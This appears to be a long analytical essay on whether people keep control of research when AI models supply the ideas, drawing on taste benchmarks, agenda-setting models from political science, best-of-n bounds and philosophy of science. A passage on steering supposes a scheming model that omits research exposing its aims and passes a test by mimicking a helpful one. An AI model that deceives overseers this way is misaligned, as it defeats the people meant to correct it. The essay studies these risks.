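| Agreement with researchers in the other pair | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
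|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have helped researchers recognise when they had good grounds for a preference. Only those preferences predicted other researchers' preferences clearly better than chance. This is a reason for caution about any plan in which people choose among a model's proposals, because on most of these comparisons a different researcher might well have sent the project in a different direction.

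For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the others did no better than chance.

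So on cases that people find clear, researchers predict one another's judgement better than models do. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it is unknown whether the researchers' judgements are right. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might have done better with more time and better tools.

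When two proposals answered the same prompt, the models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different prompts. Keeping to the question is useful in a system that supplies ideas for questions people have chosen, but it is a hindrance when someone needs to know whether a project is worth doing at all.

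People's judgements vary over time too. In an experiment reported in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 57 researchers repeatedly rated one unchanged research idea alongside AI-generated ones. Their average score for it rose by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale between the experiment's two rounds. The importance they gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria stayed about the same, so they seem to have simply become more generous.

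Ratings of an idea can also fail to predict how it will turn out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which experts judged models' ideas more novel than human researchers' ideas. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

Kanke had every proposed experiment run instead of relying on first impressions. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, sometimes alone and sometimes as a team of agents. They ranked the five before seeing results. Separate agents then attempted all the experiments, whatever their rank, and three models audited the outcomes. Of 415 experiments, the auditors and the models that checked for earlier work judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new.

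The models were much less successful at telling which of their experiments were best. Their top choice was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The top choice was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

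These models could produce worthwhile experiments but could not rank them well, so a model can have one skill without the other. We don't know whether people would have ranked them better, because Kanke had no human comparison and the auditors were also models. The agents may also have put little effort into the ranking, since every experiment was going to run anyway.

### Producing ideas once the question is given

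The planned division of labour also assumes that models are good at supplying ideas for someone else's question. In their own runs, Jaffe and Sherburn found that none of the models' 540 final submissions had a major component absent from the literature. They found none among the human experts' submissions either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% tuned a known recipe, and 8% changed some component. The AI company Prime Intellect ran experiments in which agents repeatedly tried to improve a result. No run produced a fundamentally new method, although the agents chose different experiments. Forty hours of computing may be too little to produce an invention.

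*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more open-ended test that Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents in July 2026. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers wrote down the papers' main research questions, and agents had six days to answer them without seeing the papers. These researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

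The agents failed for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Some of the directions they proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. In their own reviews, the agents identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its $3,000 budget.

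Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Still, their account fits Kanke's results, since in both the agents were better at producing promising options than at deciding which to pursue. In these cases, people had already chosen a question good enough to write a paper about, and the agents chose poorly later, when deciding whether to persist with an idea. To use their better judgement, people would therefore have to take part in those later decisions as well as choose the question.

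At the AI companies, people still do much of the proposing as well as the choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But according to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central to that training. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

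These are people's own accounts of who deserves the credit, and they may give themselves too much. The accounts also show how hard it can be to separate the idea from the help. Several OpenAI researchers said that agents still lack research taste, while one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. OpenAI sorted its agents' work between January and August by phase of research and found that high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

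### Whether people keep their taste if they stop proposing

If people do choose research questions better than models for now, they may have learned to do so by having ideas, testing them and finding out that most were wrong. Experienced researchers could get out of practice if models take over that work, and students might never learn to choose well.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, make a version of this argument about pathology. They say that someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is working correctly. They also think that researchers who can hand any question to an AI will lose their overview of the field and their feel for how difficult and useful a question is. They cite a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns of a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. This flattening makes it harder to identify the few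 far-reaching questions, and Lotz and Wenzel maintain that people still have to identify them.

A mathematician who spends a year failing to prove something may learn that all the difficulty lies in one step, and that the same step blocks several other problems. She then has good reason to think that a method for getting past it would be valuable. If an AI system had returned the proof overnight, along with proofs of twenty routine results, she might be just as skilled at choosing questions, but she would have fewer clues to which of the results mattered.

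The usual reply is that people often choose well among ideas they did not produce. Journal editors select papers that other people wrote, and many professors direct students' projects long after they have stopped running experiments themselves. In a study by Baig and colleagues, researchers judging proposals written entirely by a model agreed fairly often on the clearest cases.

Kanke's experiment with AI models provides some support for the view that choosing questions and producing ideas are different skills. An agent that had designed a set of experiments was not measurably better at predicting their results than a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and short descriptions of the experiments. Both forecast the probability that each experiment would meet a target set in advance. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between that probability and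 the outcome, counted as 1 if the experiment met the target and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The designer's score was lower by only 0.006 (the 95% confidence interval for the designer's score minus the copy's was −0.021 to 0.009).

That result covers a short piece of work by a model, so it can't show what years of proposing and testing ideas do for a person. The examples of editors and professors are also limited, because most of them did their own research before they began to judge other people's. They suggest that people can keep their taste after they stop proposing ideas, but they offer little evidence about whether a student could acquire it without ever proposing any.

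Supervisors also learn from watching others work. A professor whose student is stuck for two years finds out that the problem is hard, and usually hears why. Someone who receives a finished answer from a model doesn't learn this unless the answer comes with a record of what was tried and where it failed. People may therefore learn less from supervising models than from supervising students, even if the ideas are just as good.

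Delegation could improve judgement in some fields, though. A researcher who has to do everything personally may see the results of only a few projects a year. With agents to run the experiments, the same person might choose dozens of questions, predict the results and find out soon afterwards whether the predictions were right. People could then practise choosing questions without proposing the methods themselves. This works only if the results come quickly and show clearly whether the question was worth asking. People would get little of this feedback in the conceptual parts of alignment research, where they may argue for years about whether an approach is sound.

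No direct evidence settles the matter yet. Lotz and Wenzel, following earlier work on pathology, describe loss of skill as a risk but don't measure it. A proper test would follow researchers who leave most of the ideas to models and similar researchers who keep proposing their own, then compare how well each group picks questions over several years. The results would be hard to interpret if experts agree as little as they did in Baig and colleagues' first round, because ordinary disagreement could hide a real decline. The test would need questions whose value eventually becomes clear, and a record of what each researcher thought of them beforehand.

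## How much control lies with the party that supplies the options

Even researchers with excellent taste can choose only among the options they have. Political scientists have studied this limit since the 1960s, mostly in elections, legislatures and city government. In 1960 E. E. Schattschneider argued that no political conflict matters more than the one about which issues people will fight over, as Baumgartner recounts in *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*.

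Two years later, in *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used a similar idea to criticise how their colleagues measured power. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, largely by looking at who managed to start or veto important policies. Bachrach and Baratz replied that people also exercise power by upholding values and procedural rules that keep some issues from coming up at all, and that when this works best, researchers have no decision to observe.

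A New Haven commission never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power, but Bachrach and Baratz thought it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. A researcher who approves every plan a model gives her has what economists call formal authority, the right to decide. Her approvals are similarly ambiguous, because they could mean either that the model has learned what she wants or that she has never seen an alternative.

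### One offer and a fallback

An economic model lets us calculate how much power the proposer has. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no spending at all. The public body, called the setter, cannot change the fallback. The model assumes that the setter knows what each voter prefers and wants to spend as much as it can.

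The same reasoning works for a single chooser. Suppose a laboratory is dividing a year's work between explaining why models deceive people and building tools to detect deception. The possible splits run from 0 (all explanation) to 10 (all detection). The chooser's ideal is 3, and the proposer's is 8. Each prefers whatever is closest to their own ideal, and the chooser accepts any offer that is at least as close to 3 as the fallback is.

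If the fallback is q, the chooser accepts an offer x when |x − 3| ≤ |q − 3|. The outcome is therefore

min(8, 3 + |q − 3|).

Suppose the fallback is 9, perhaps because an existing contract commits the laboratory almost entirely to detection. The chooser's ideal is 3, so the fallback is 6 points away and an offer of 8 is only 5 points away. She accepts 8, which is exactly what the proposer wanted. If the fallback is 4, she accepts nothing above 4, so the result is 4 whether the proposer offers 4 or offers nothing. She would rather have 3, but the proposer doesn't offer it.

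The table adds other fallbacks and shows what happens when a second proposer competes with the first. Both proposers know what the chooser wants and can revise their offers until neither gains by changing.

| Fallback | Offers the chooser accepts | Outcome with one proposer, who wants 8 | Outcome with a rival who wants 6 | Outcome with a rival who wants 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 to 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
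| 6 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When there is only one proposer, the outcome can fall anywhere between the chooser's ideal and the proposer's, and the chooser never has a reason to reject the offer. A record of her approvals would look the same in every case, so it could not show how much control she had.

A poor fallback weakens her position even when her ideal lies between it and the proposer's. With a fallback of 1, the laboratory would do slightly more explanation than she wants, and the proposer can use this to get her to accept 5. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend,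 because the department's plan is the only way to replace it.

Romer and Rosenthal expected the same effect in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit based on the district's 1916 finances. The limit was zero in many districts, and they predicted that districts with low limits would spend more than otherwise similar ones. They also warned that requiring every agency to justify its budget from zero might strengthen the agencies, since nobody wants an essential service to close.

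A laboratory's fallback is usually whatever its researchers would do without the model's ideas. If they are running a good programme of their own, they can refuse many of those ideas without losing much, but they lose more by refusing if they have let that programme lapse or lost the skill to run one. The model can then gain power over the years even if its capabilities and goals stay the same.

### Rivals, menus and the chooser's own ideas

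A second proposer helps only if it wants something different from the first. A copy of the original proposer would also want 8, so it would change nothing. A rival who wants 6 can win by offering 6, because the original proposer could beat that offer only by going below 6, which it would like less than 6. A rival who wants 1 helps more. Each proposer can then win by offering something slightly closer to 3 than the other does, so both keep moving until they offer 3.

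Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition in their own setting would bring budgets all the way to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter with some of its power. Competition in the example works so well partly because proposers can enter freely and see exactly what the chooser wants.

A full menu would give the chooser what she wants. If she can pick any point from 0 to 10, she picks her preferred point, 3, whatever the fallback is and whoever wrote the menu. The menu's range matters much more than its length, because even with a hundred plans between 7 and 9, she can pick nothing lower than 7.

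She can also write a plan herself. Suppose she could draft a plan at 3, but the effort would be as bad for her as having a plan 2 points away from her ideal. She would then refuse any offer above 5, so the proposer has to offer 5 even if the fallback is 9. She gains this without writing anything, as long as the proposer knows she could.

The model simplifies real choices. In a later chapter, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal acknowledges that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The chooser in the example knows exactly where each offer falls, but someone reading a real research plan may take it for a 4 and discover months later, when the details of the detection tool have taken over the project, that it was a 7.

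Lupia (1992) assumes conditions closer to this situation. Voters are unsure what the setter wants and know more about the status quo than about the proposal, but they can use endorsements from credible sources. For an AI's research plan, the endorsement might come from an outside reviewer whose views the chooser already knows. That reviewer could tell her where a plan really falls without proposing one.

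### Why a committee is easier to steer

A better-known result about agendas seems to give the proposer much more power. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when a group decides by majority vote among proposals that differ in several respects, a series of votes can generally lead from almost any proposal to almost any other. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore lead the group to almost any outcome, even one that every member likes less than the starting point.

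This sounds impossible, but Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give a small example that shows how it works. Put in terms of research, three researchers are choosing among four projects, W, X, Y and Z, and their current project is Z. They rank the projects as follows, from best to worst:

| Researcher | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
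| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

The proposer wants W. It first proposes replacing Z with Y, and researchers 2 and 3 agree. It then proposes X, which researchers 1 and 2 prefer to Y. Finally it proposes W, which researchers 1 and 3 prefer to X. The group now has W, although all three researchers prefer their original project, Z, to W.

In McKelvey's original argument, people vote on each proposal without thinking about what will come next. Ali and colleagues found that even when voters look ahead, the proposer can still get its favourite outcome from any starting point if it can adapt each proposal to the votes so far and has enough rounds. This also requires that for every option other than the proposer's favourite, there is another that both the proposer and a majority prefer to it. The four projects meet this condition, and in the standard spatial model it almost always holds when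 options vary along three or more dimensions.

In practice, this control has limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, found strong pressures towards the centre of the group's preferences, so plausible agendas will probably end near the middle. But *Agenda manipulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that cycles like the one among the three researchers can arise even when each member simply prefers the proposal closest to their own ideal.

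McKelvey's result does not apply to one person with consistent preferences. If she prefers Y to Z, X to Y and W to X, consistency requires that she also prefer W to Z. A series of offers cannot bring her back to Z, because she accepts only offers that improve on what she has. In the example with the 0 to 10 scale, extra rounds of offers would change nothing, because once the plan is at 5, any plan closer to 8 is worse for her and she refuses it. A bad fallback still gives the proposer power, but the proposer cannot make her worse off than that fallback.

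Real people are only roughly consistent. The 57 researchers who repeatedly rated one unchanged idea became more generous over time. A chooser whose standards loosen like this might accept, in several small steps, a project she would have refused at the start. Comparing the latest plan with the original fallback, as well as with the previous plan, is a simple precaution. The same check protects a committee. In a final vote between W and Z, the three researchers would have unanimously kept Z.

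### A proposer with no aim of its own

The setter model assumes that the proposer wants something. A language model might have no preference about where a project goes, and simply produce proposals that vary in how much they are worth to the chooser. Suppose these values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser picks the best of n independent proposals. On average she gets

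μ + m(n)σ,

where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The lookup table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the expected maximum of 10 draws at 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and of 100 draws at 2.51. Picking the best of ten proposals therefore gains an average of 1.54 standard deviations over taking one at random. Reading another 90 proposals adds less than one more standard deviation.

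The gain is smaller when the proposals resemble one another. Suppose the values of any two proposals have a correlation of ρ. One can think of each value as the sum of a part that all the proposals share and a part of its own. Choosing cannot improve the shared part, and the standard deviation of the separate part is σ√(1 − ρ), so the average becomes

μ + m(n)σ√(1 − ρ).

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to work out such cases from the independent one. With a correlation of 0.75, the square root of one minus the correlation is one half, so the gain halves to 0.77 standard deviations for ten proposals and 1.25 for a hundred. A hundred proposals this similar are worth about as much to the chooser as six independent ones. The 0.75 is illustrative, though several studies have found that ideas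 from language models are unusually alike.

The calculation also assumes that she can recognise the best proposal. If the proposals are independent and her impressions of them correlate at r with their real value to her, her average gain is only r times as large. With r = 0.5, the best-looking of ten proposals is 0.77 standard deviations better than average. This could be a serious limit in AI safety research, given how little researchers agreed about proposals in the study by Baig and colleagues.

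A proposer without an aim can still determine most of the outcome, because it sets the mean, the spread and the similarity of the proposals. Suppose its plans for the laboratory average 8, perhaps because most published work is about detection, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The plan closest to the chooser's ideal of 3 will average about 6.5 if she sees ten plans and about 5.5 if she sees a hundred. If the correlation between plans is 0.75, the best of ten averages about 7.2. She chooses freely each time, but with ten plans her choice is on average much closer to the proposer's mean than to her ideal, and with a hundred independent plans it is still only about halfway between them.

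### Counting the choice in bits

One can also measure the chooser's contribution as information. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, so accepting or rejecting a single plan carries at most one bit. Picking one of n options carries at most log₂ n bits, which is about 3.3 bits for a list of ten and 6.6 for a list of a hundred. The amount is smaller if the choice is predictable, and someone who always takes the system's top-ranked option contributes no information.

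Picking from a list of ten changes the kind of proposal that gets through by less than 3.3 bits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied this as a way of improving a language model's answers. A program draws n answers, scores them and keeps the best. To measure the effect, Beirami and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each answer is after selection with how likely it was before. If p(y) is the probability that the model produces answer y, and q(y) is the probability that y is the answer kept, the divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the answers kept. They proved that it is at most

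log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. For n = 10 this is 1.40, or about 2.0 bits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same limit.

The figure is lower than 3.3 because most winners are a little below the very top of the proposer's output. Let u be the fraction of that output that a given proposal beats. Before selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the winners from lists of ten, its density is 10u⁹. A proposal at the very top is therefore ten times as common among the winners as it was before selection, a shift of 3.3 bits. The shift is smaller for proposals below the top, and the average over all winners is 2.0 bits.

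Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is close to exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice but can be far too high otherwise. In their simplest example, a model has only two possible answers, each equally likely, so drawing a thousand answers and keeping the best can shift the result by no more than one bit. If a proposer keeps repeating the same few options, the chooser has little influence over the result, even with a long list.

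Either figure looks small beside the number of choices in a full research plan. Suppose a plan involves 30 decisions, such as which data to use and what counts as a failure, each with two plausible options. That makes just over a billion possible plans, so specifying one takes 30 bits. Someone who picks from a list of ten supplies at most 3.3 of those bits. Whoever wrote the question supplied some more by ruling out plans that would not answer it, but the proposer settled most of the rest.

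But this is a poor argument that the proposer has most of the control, because bits do not measure importance. Deciding whether to test a drug on patients takes one bit, while naming the files in the analysis may take hundreds. A person who makes only the first decision has far more influence over what happens than a system that makes all the others. A proposer may also determine what the whole project finds out by settling a single matter, such as whether a misleading but true statement counts as deception.

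The same problem arises with the normal distribution. Choosing the best of ten independent proposals shifts the distribution by 2.0 bits whether σ is large or small. That choice may make the difference between a breakthrough and a wasted year if the proposals differ greatly in value, but it gains the chooser almost nothing if they are nearly equal.

### Steering with and without intent

The chooser's control therefore depends on how good her fallback is, how widely the options range, how many independent proposers there are, and whether she can add options or refuse them all. A person can be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. Pertl had a good deal of power to refuse the gluing idea, since her laboratory had its own research to return to, and Co-Scientist lets scientists add hypotheses. But she had very little power to select, because she had only one system and one idea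 to choose from.

Neither calculation shows whether a proposer that narrows the options intends to do so. Bachrach and Baratz recognised that people can dominate a community without realising it, simply because nobody has seriously challenged their position. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises them for not distinguishing issues that someone covertly keeps off the agenda from those kept off by a general bias. The criticism is fair, and the distinction matters because the two cases call for different remedies.

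An AI system could narrow a person's options in either way. A scheming model might leave out a line of research because that research would expose its aims, while a model with no such aims might leave it out because few people have written about it. Some cases fall in between. Google's developers deliberately chose the criteria that Co-Scientist applies by default, but presumably not to keep any particular cancer treatment off Pertl's list.

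Asking for more options helps against an unintended bias, as long as the proposals vary enough. A hundred independent plans centred on 8 will usually include one near 5.5. Asking for more does nothing against a deliberate proposer when the fallback is 9, because the proposer can write a hundred different plans that all come to 8. A second proposer can help in both cases, but a model trained on the same literature may share the bias, and a copy of a scheming model may share its aims. A good fallback also helps in both cases, because the chooser can refuse a bad list without knowing why it is bad.

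In principle, changing the fallback could also help to tell a deliberate proposer from a merely biased one. If the fallback moves from 9 to 1, the chooser will accept nothing above 5. A deliberate proposer that wants 8 will then lower its offer from 8 to 5, while a biased one will go on producing plans around 8, most of which she will refuse. A helpful proposer might also change its offer, but it should move towards the chooser's ideal of 3 and stay there, rather than stop at the most she will accept. To run this test, the chooser needs to know her own ideal and judge accurately where each plan falls. A scheming model that recognised the test could also pass it by offering what a helpful one would.

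## Ideas that are never proposed, and how a list shapes judgement

The chooser in the setter model knows that a plan at 3 is possible even when nobody offers it. A researcher reading an AI's list of ideas has no scale of possible ideas to compare it with, so she may rank every idea on the list correctly without learning that a better one is missing. Reading the list may also change her preferences, and with them her judgement of the ideas.

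### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In 1989 van Fraassen objected that the comparison covers only the hypotheses somebody has thought of. If they are all false, even a careful comparison selects a false hypothesis, the best of a bad lot.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Finnur Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and notices that some cheese has disappeared. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very improbable, because a mouse, which is a much more likely explanation, is not on the list.

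Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) argue in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the inference needs the further premise that no explanation people have failed to think of is as good as the best one they have.

The same is true of a researcher choosing from a list of ideas. Let p be the probability that the list contains a good idea, and c the probability that she picks a good one if there is one. Her chance of ending up with a good idea is pc, which can't exceed p however well she chooses. If p is 0.4 and c is 0.8, her chance is 0.32. Perfect judgement would raise it to 0.4, while a better list with p = 0.6 would raise it to 0.48 with no change in her judgement. She can avoid a bad idea by rejecting the whole list, but she still won't have a good one.

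Peter Lipton, a leading defender of inference to the best explanation, suggested comparing a hypothesis with its own negation, which covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Dellsén replies that a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables, "someone broke in" explains all of this, but "it is not the case that someone broke in" explains none of it. The comparison would therefore favour almost any explanation, however poor.

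Lipton also argued that people who rank theories reliably must be good at thinking of them. He reasoned that reliable ranking needs background theories that are roughly true, and that scientists got those theories by thinking up candidates and ranking them. Dellsén objects that this mixes two kinds of reliability. Because evidence can mislead, scientists can rank theories correctly by the evidence they have while their background theories are badly wrong. A simpler objection applies when a model writes the list, because one party thinks of the ideas and another ranks them. A researcher's sound background knowledge is evidence that her field has been good at thinking up theories, but it is little evidence that the model's list is good.

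*Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?* (Schupbach, 2014) defends the inference by arguing that the fault lies in its inputs, just as a valid deduction can reach a false conclusion from false premises. Dellsén answers that in the mouse case the premises are true, since the prank is the best explanation available. Even if Schupbach is right, his defence would not help a researcher who relies on a model for her hypotheses, because it places the fault with the model that supplied them.

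Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, requires people to have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they infer the best one. Davey notes that this pushes the inference to a relatively late stage of inquiry. But researchers often ask a model for ideas at the start of a project, sometimes because they don't know the field, and that is when they are least able to meet this condition.

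The bad lot argument is about what to believe, though, and a research idea can be worth testing even if it is probably false. Testing can also expose a bad lot. If every compound on a list fails to shrink a tumour, the researcher learns that she needs other compounds. A list whose best idea works moderately well is more of a problem, because she may publish the result and never look for a better idea.

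### Rivals that nobody had conceived

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that science has repeatedly faced bad lots. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, gives the example of mechanics, where Aristotle's theory gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. The evidence available when each earlier theory dominated also strongly supported the later ones, but nobody had thought of them yet. Stanford infers that today's best theories probably also have well-supported rivals that nobody has thought of.

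Philip Kitcher answered a similar worry by arguing that scientists need not lose confidence in a theory until somebody produces a serious rival. That is a reasonable policy about belief, but it is less useful for deciding what to work on for a year, since someone has to fund the search that might find a rival.

Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber replied that Stanford's history mostly shows the limits of individual scientists, and that today's larger, better connected scientific communities may miss less. Dellsén argues in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that the risk of a missed rival depends on social and historical factors, such as how a scientific community is organised and how long ago a theory first appeared. If many capable people have looked for a rival for decades without finding one, that is some evidence that none exists. A list that a model wrote overnight may draw on papers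 that went through such a test, but nobody has yet spent time looking for what the list left out.

A model's list can also omit ideas that people already have. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* discusses William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London. Farr found that deaths were most common on low ground and blamed noxious air that collected there. The low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. An AI system trained on his records might have predicted deaths even better than he did, but the records were organised around air, so they could not reveal the true cause. John Snow, another London physician, was already arguing that water carried the disease. Someone relying on Farr's records could have found the missing idea by asking Snow, unlike the theories in Stanford's problem, which nobody has conceived of.

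Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett described a related danger in *Nature* in 2024. Scientists who use AI tools may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. Messeri and Crockett called this an illusion of exploratory breadth, and a long list could easily encourage it. If a system reads more than 700 papers and considers 108 strategies, as Co-Scientist did for Pertl, the search looks thorough, but neither number measures how much of the range of possible strategies it covered. Messeri and Crockett argued that the illusion is a risk and did not measure how often scientists have it.

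### How narrow AI proposals are

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured the range of ideas directly. They ran five idea-generating systems, including a version of Co-Scientist, with five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and all but the simplest system could search for more. The runs produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power.

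Tang and Yang compared the ideas using a program that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. The distance between two texts is 0 when their lists point in the same direction and grows as their subjects diverge.

| Measure | Human papers used for comparison | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | The starting papers in that area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
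| Distance from the five starting papers | Later papers that cite at least one of the five | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's most frequent keywords in the following year | Later papers that cite at least one of the five | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers, and they stayed closer to where they began. The difference in spread appeared in all 12 fields except mathematics.

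The second comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A later paper counts as a human follow-up if it cites just one of the five starting papers, perhaps in passing, whereas the model was given all five and asked to build on them. Finished papers also contain specific materials and results, which may make their texts differ more than short proposals do. The first comparison avoids the citation problem but still compares proposals with finished work.

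Four of the five models were fairly small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, with an average distance of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers. It was also the only model whose ideas fell in areas where human papers receive about as many citations as the follow-up papers did, while the other models' ideas fell in less-cited areas.

Tang and Yang also had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. That might please someone who wants people to choose the questions, but a person who relies on such a list to find other questions will learn little from it.

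Asking for novelty did not close the gap. Every system's instructions called for novel ideas, and Agent Laboratory's called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were further from the starting papers than any other system's, at 0.382, close to the human figure of 0.410. But they were also the least varied, with an average distance from one another of 0.541. The agents seem to have moved away from the starting papers in much the same direction each time.

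Every system received an instruction of this kind, so the study can't show how much narrower the ideas would have been without it. Tang and Yang also didn't test the more obvious way to ask for variety, which is to show a model its earlier ideas and ask for something different from all of them. Assigning topics, as Zhong and colleagues did for some of their agents, may work better than asking for novelty.

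### Whether science itself is narrowing

Narrow proposals matter more if researchers act on them. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, looked for signs of this in grant applications. They studied awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with confidential applications from two universities. They used the wording of each abstract to estimate how much of it a language model had written or revised, then measured how far its subject lay from the projects the same agency had funded the year before.

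Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more AI involvement were closer to recently funded work. In a ranking by distinctiveness, NSF abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI involvement were about 5 percentile points lower than those at the 25th. For NIH abstracts, the difference was about 4 points.

Qian and colleagues tested whether models were just making everyone's prose sound alike by having a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common. The abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed. They also compared each scientist's applications only with that scientist's other applications, so the result doesn't come from cautious people using AI more. But the result is still a correlation, and scientists may write their adventurous proposals by hand and use a model for routine ones. In that case, the choice of project would explain the use of AI, rather than the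 reverse.

At the NIH, applications with high AI involvement were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding. There was no such link at the NSF. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian said that AI might help individual scientists succeed while their ideas converge.

A much larger study found the same contrast between individual and collective effects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, since published in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet samples of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI-assisted work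 were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same work done without AI.

This is weak evidence about lists of ideas. The papers date back to 1980, and "AI" mostly means machine learning that scientists used to analyse data. Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the supply of data, since AI-assisted work concentrates where data are plentiful, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their study supports the more general point that a tool can help each user while drawing many of them towards the same problems. A language model could do this through the ideas it proposes, even in fields with little data.

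### How reading a list changes the reader

An irrelevant starting point can shift a judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65.

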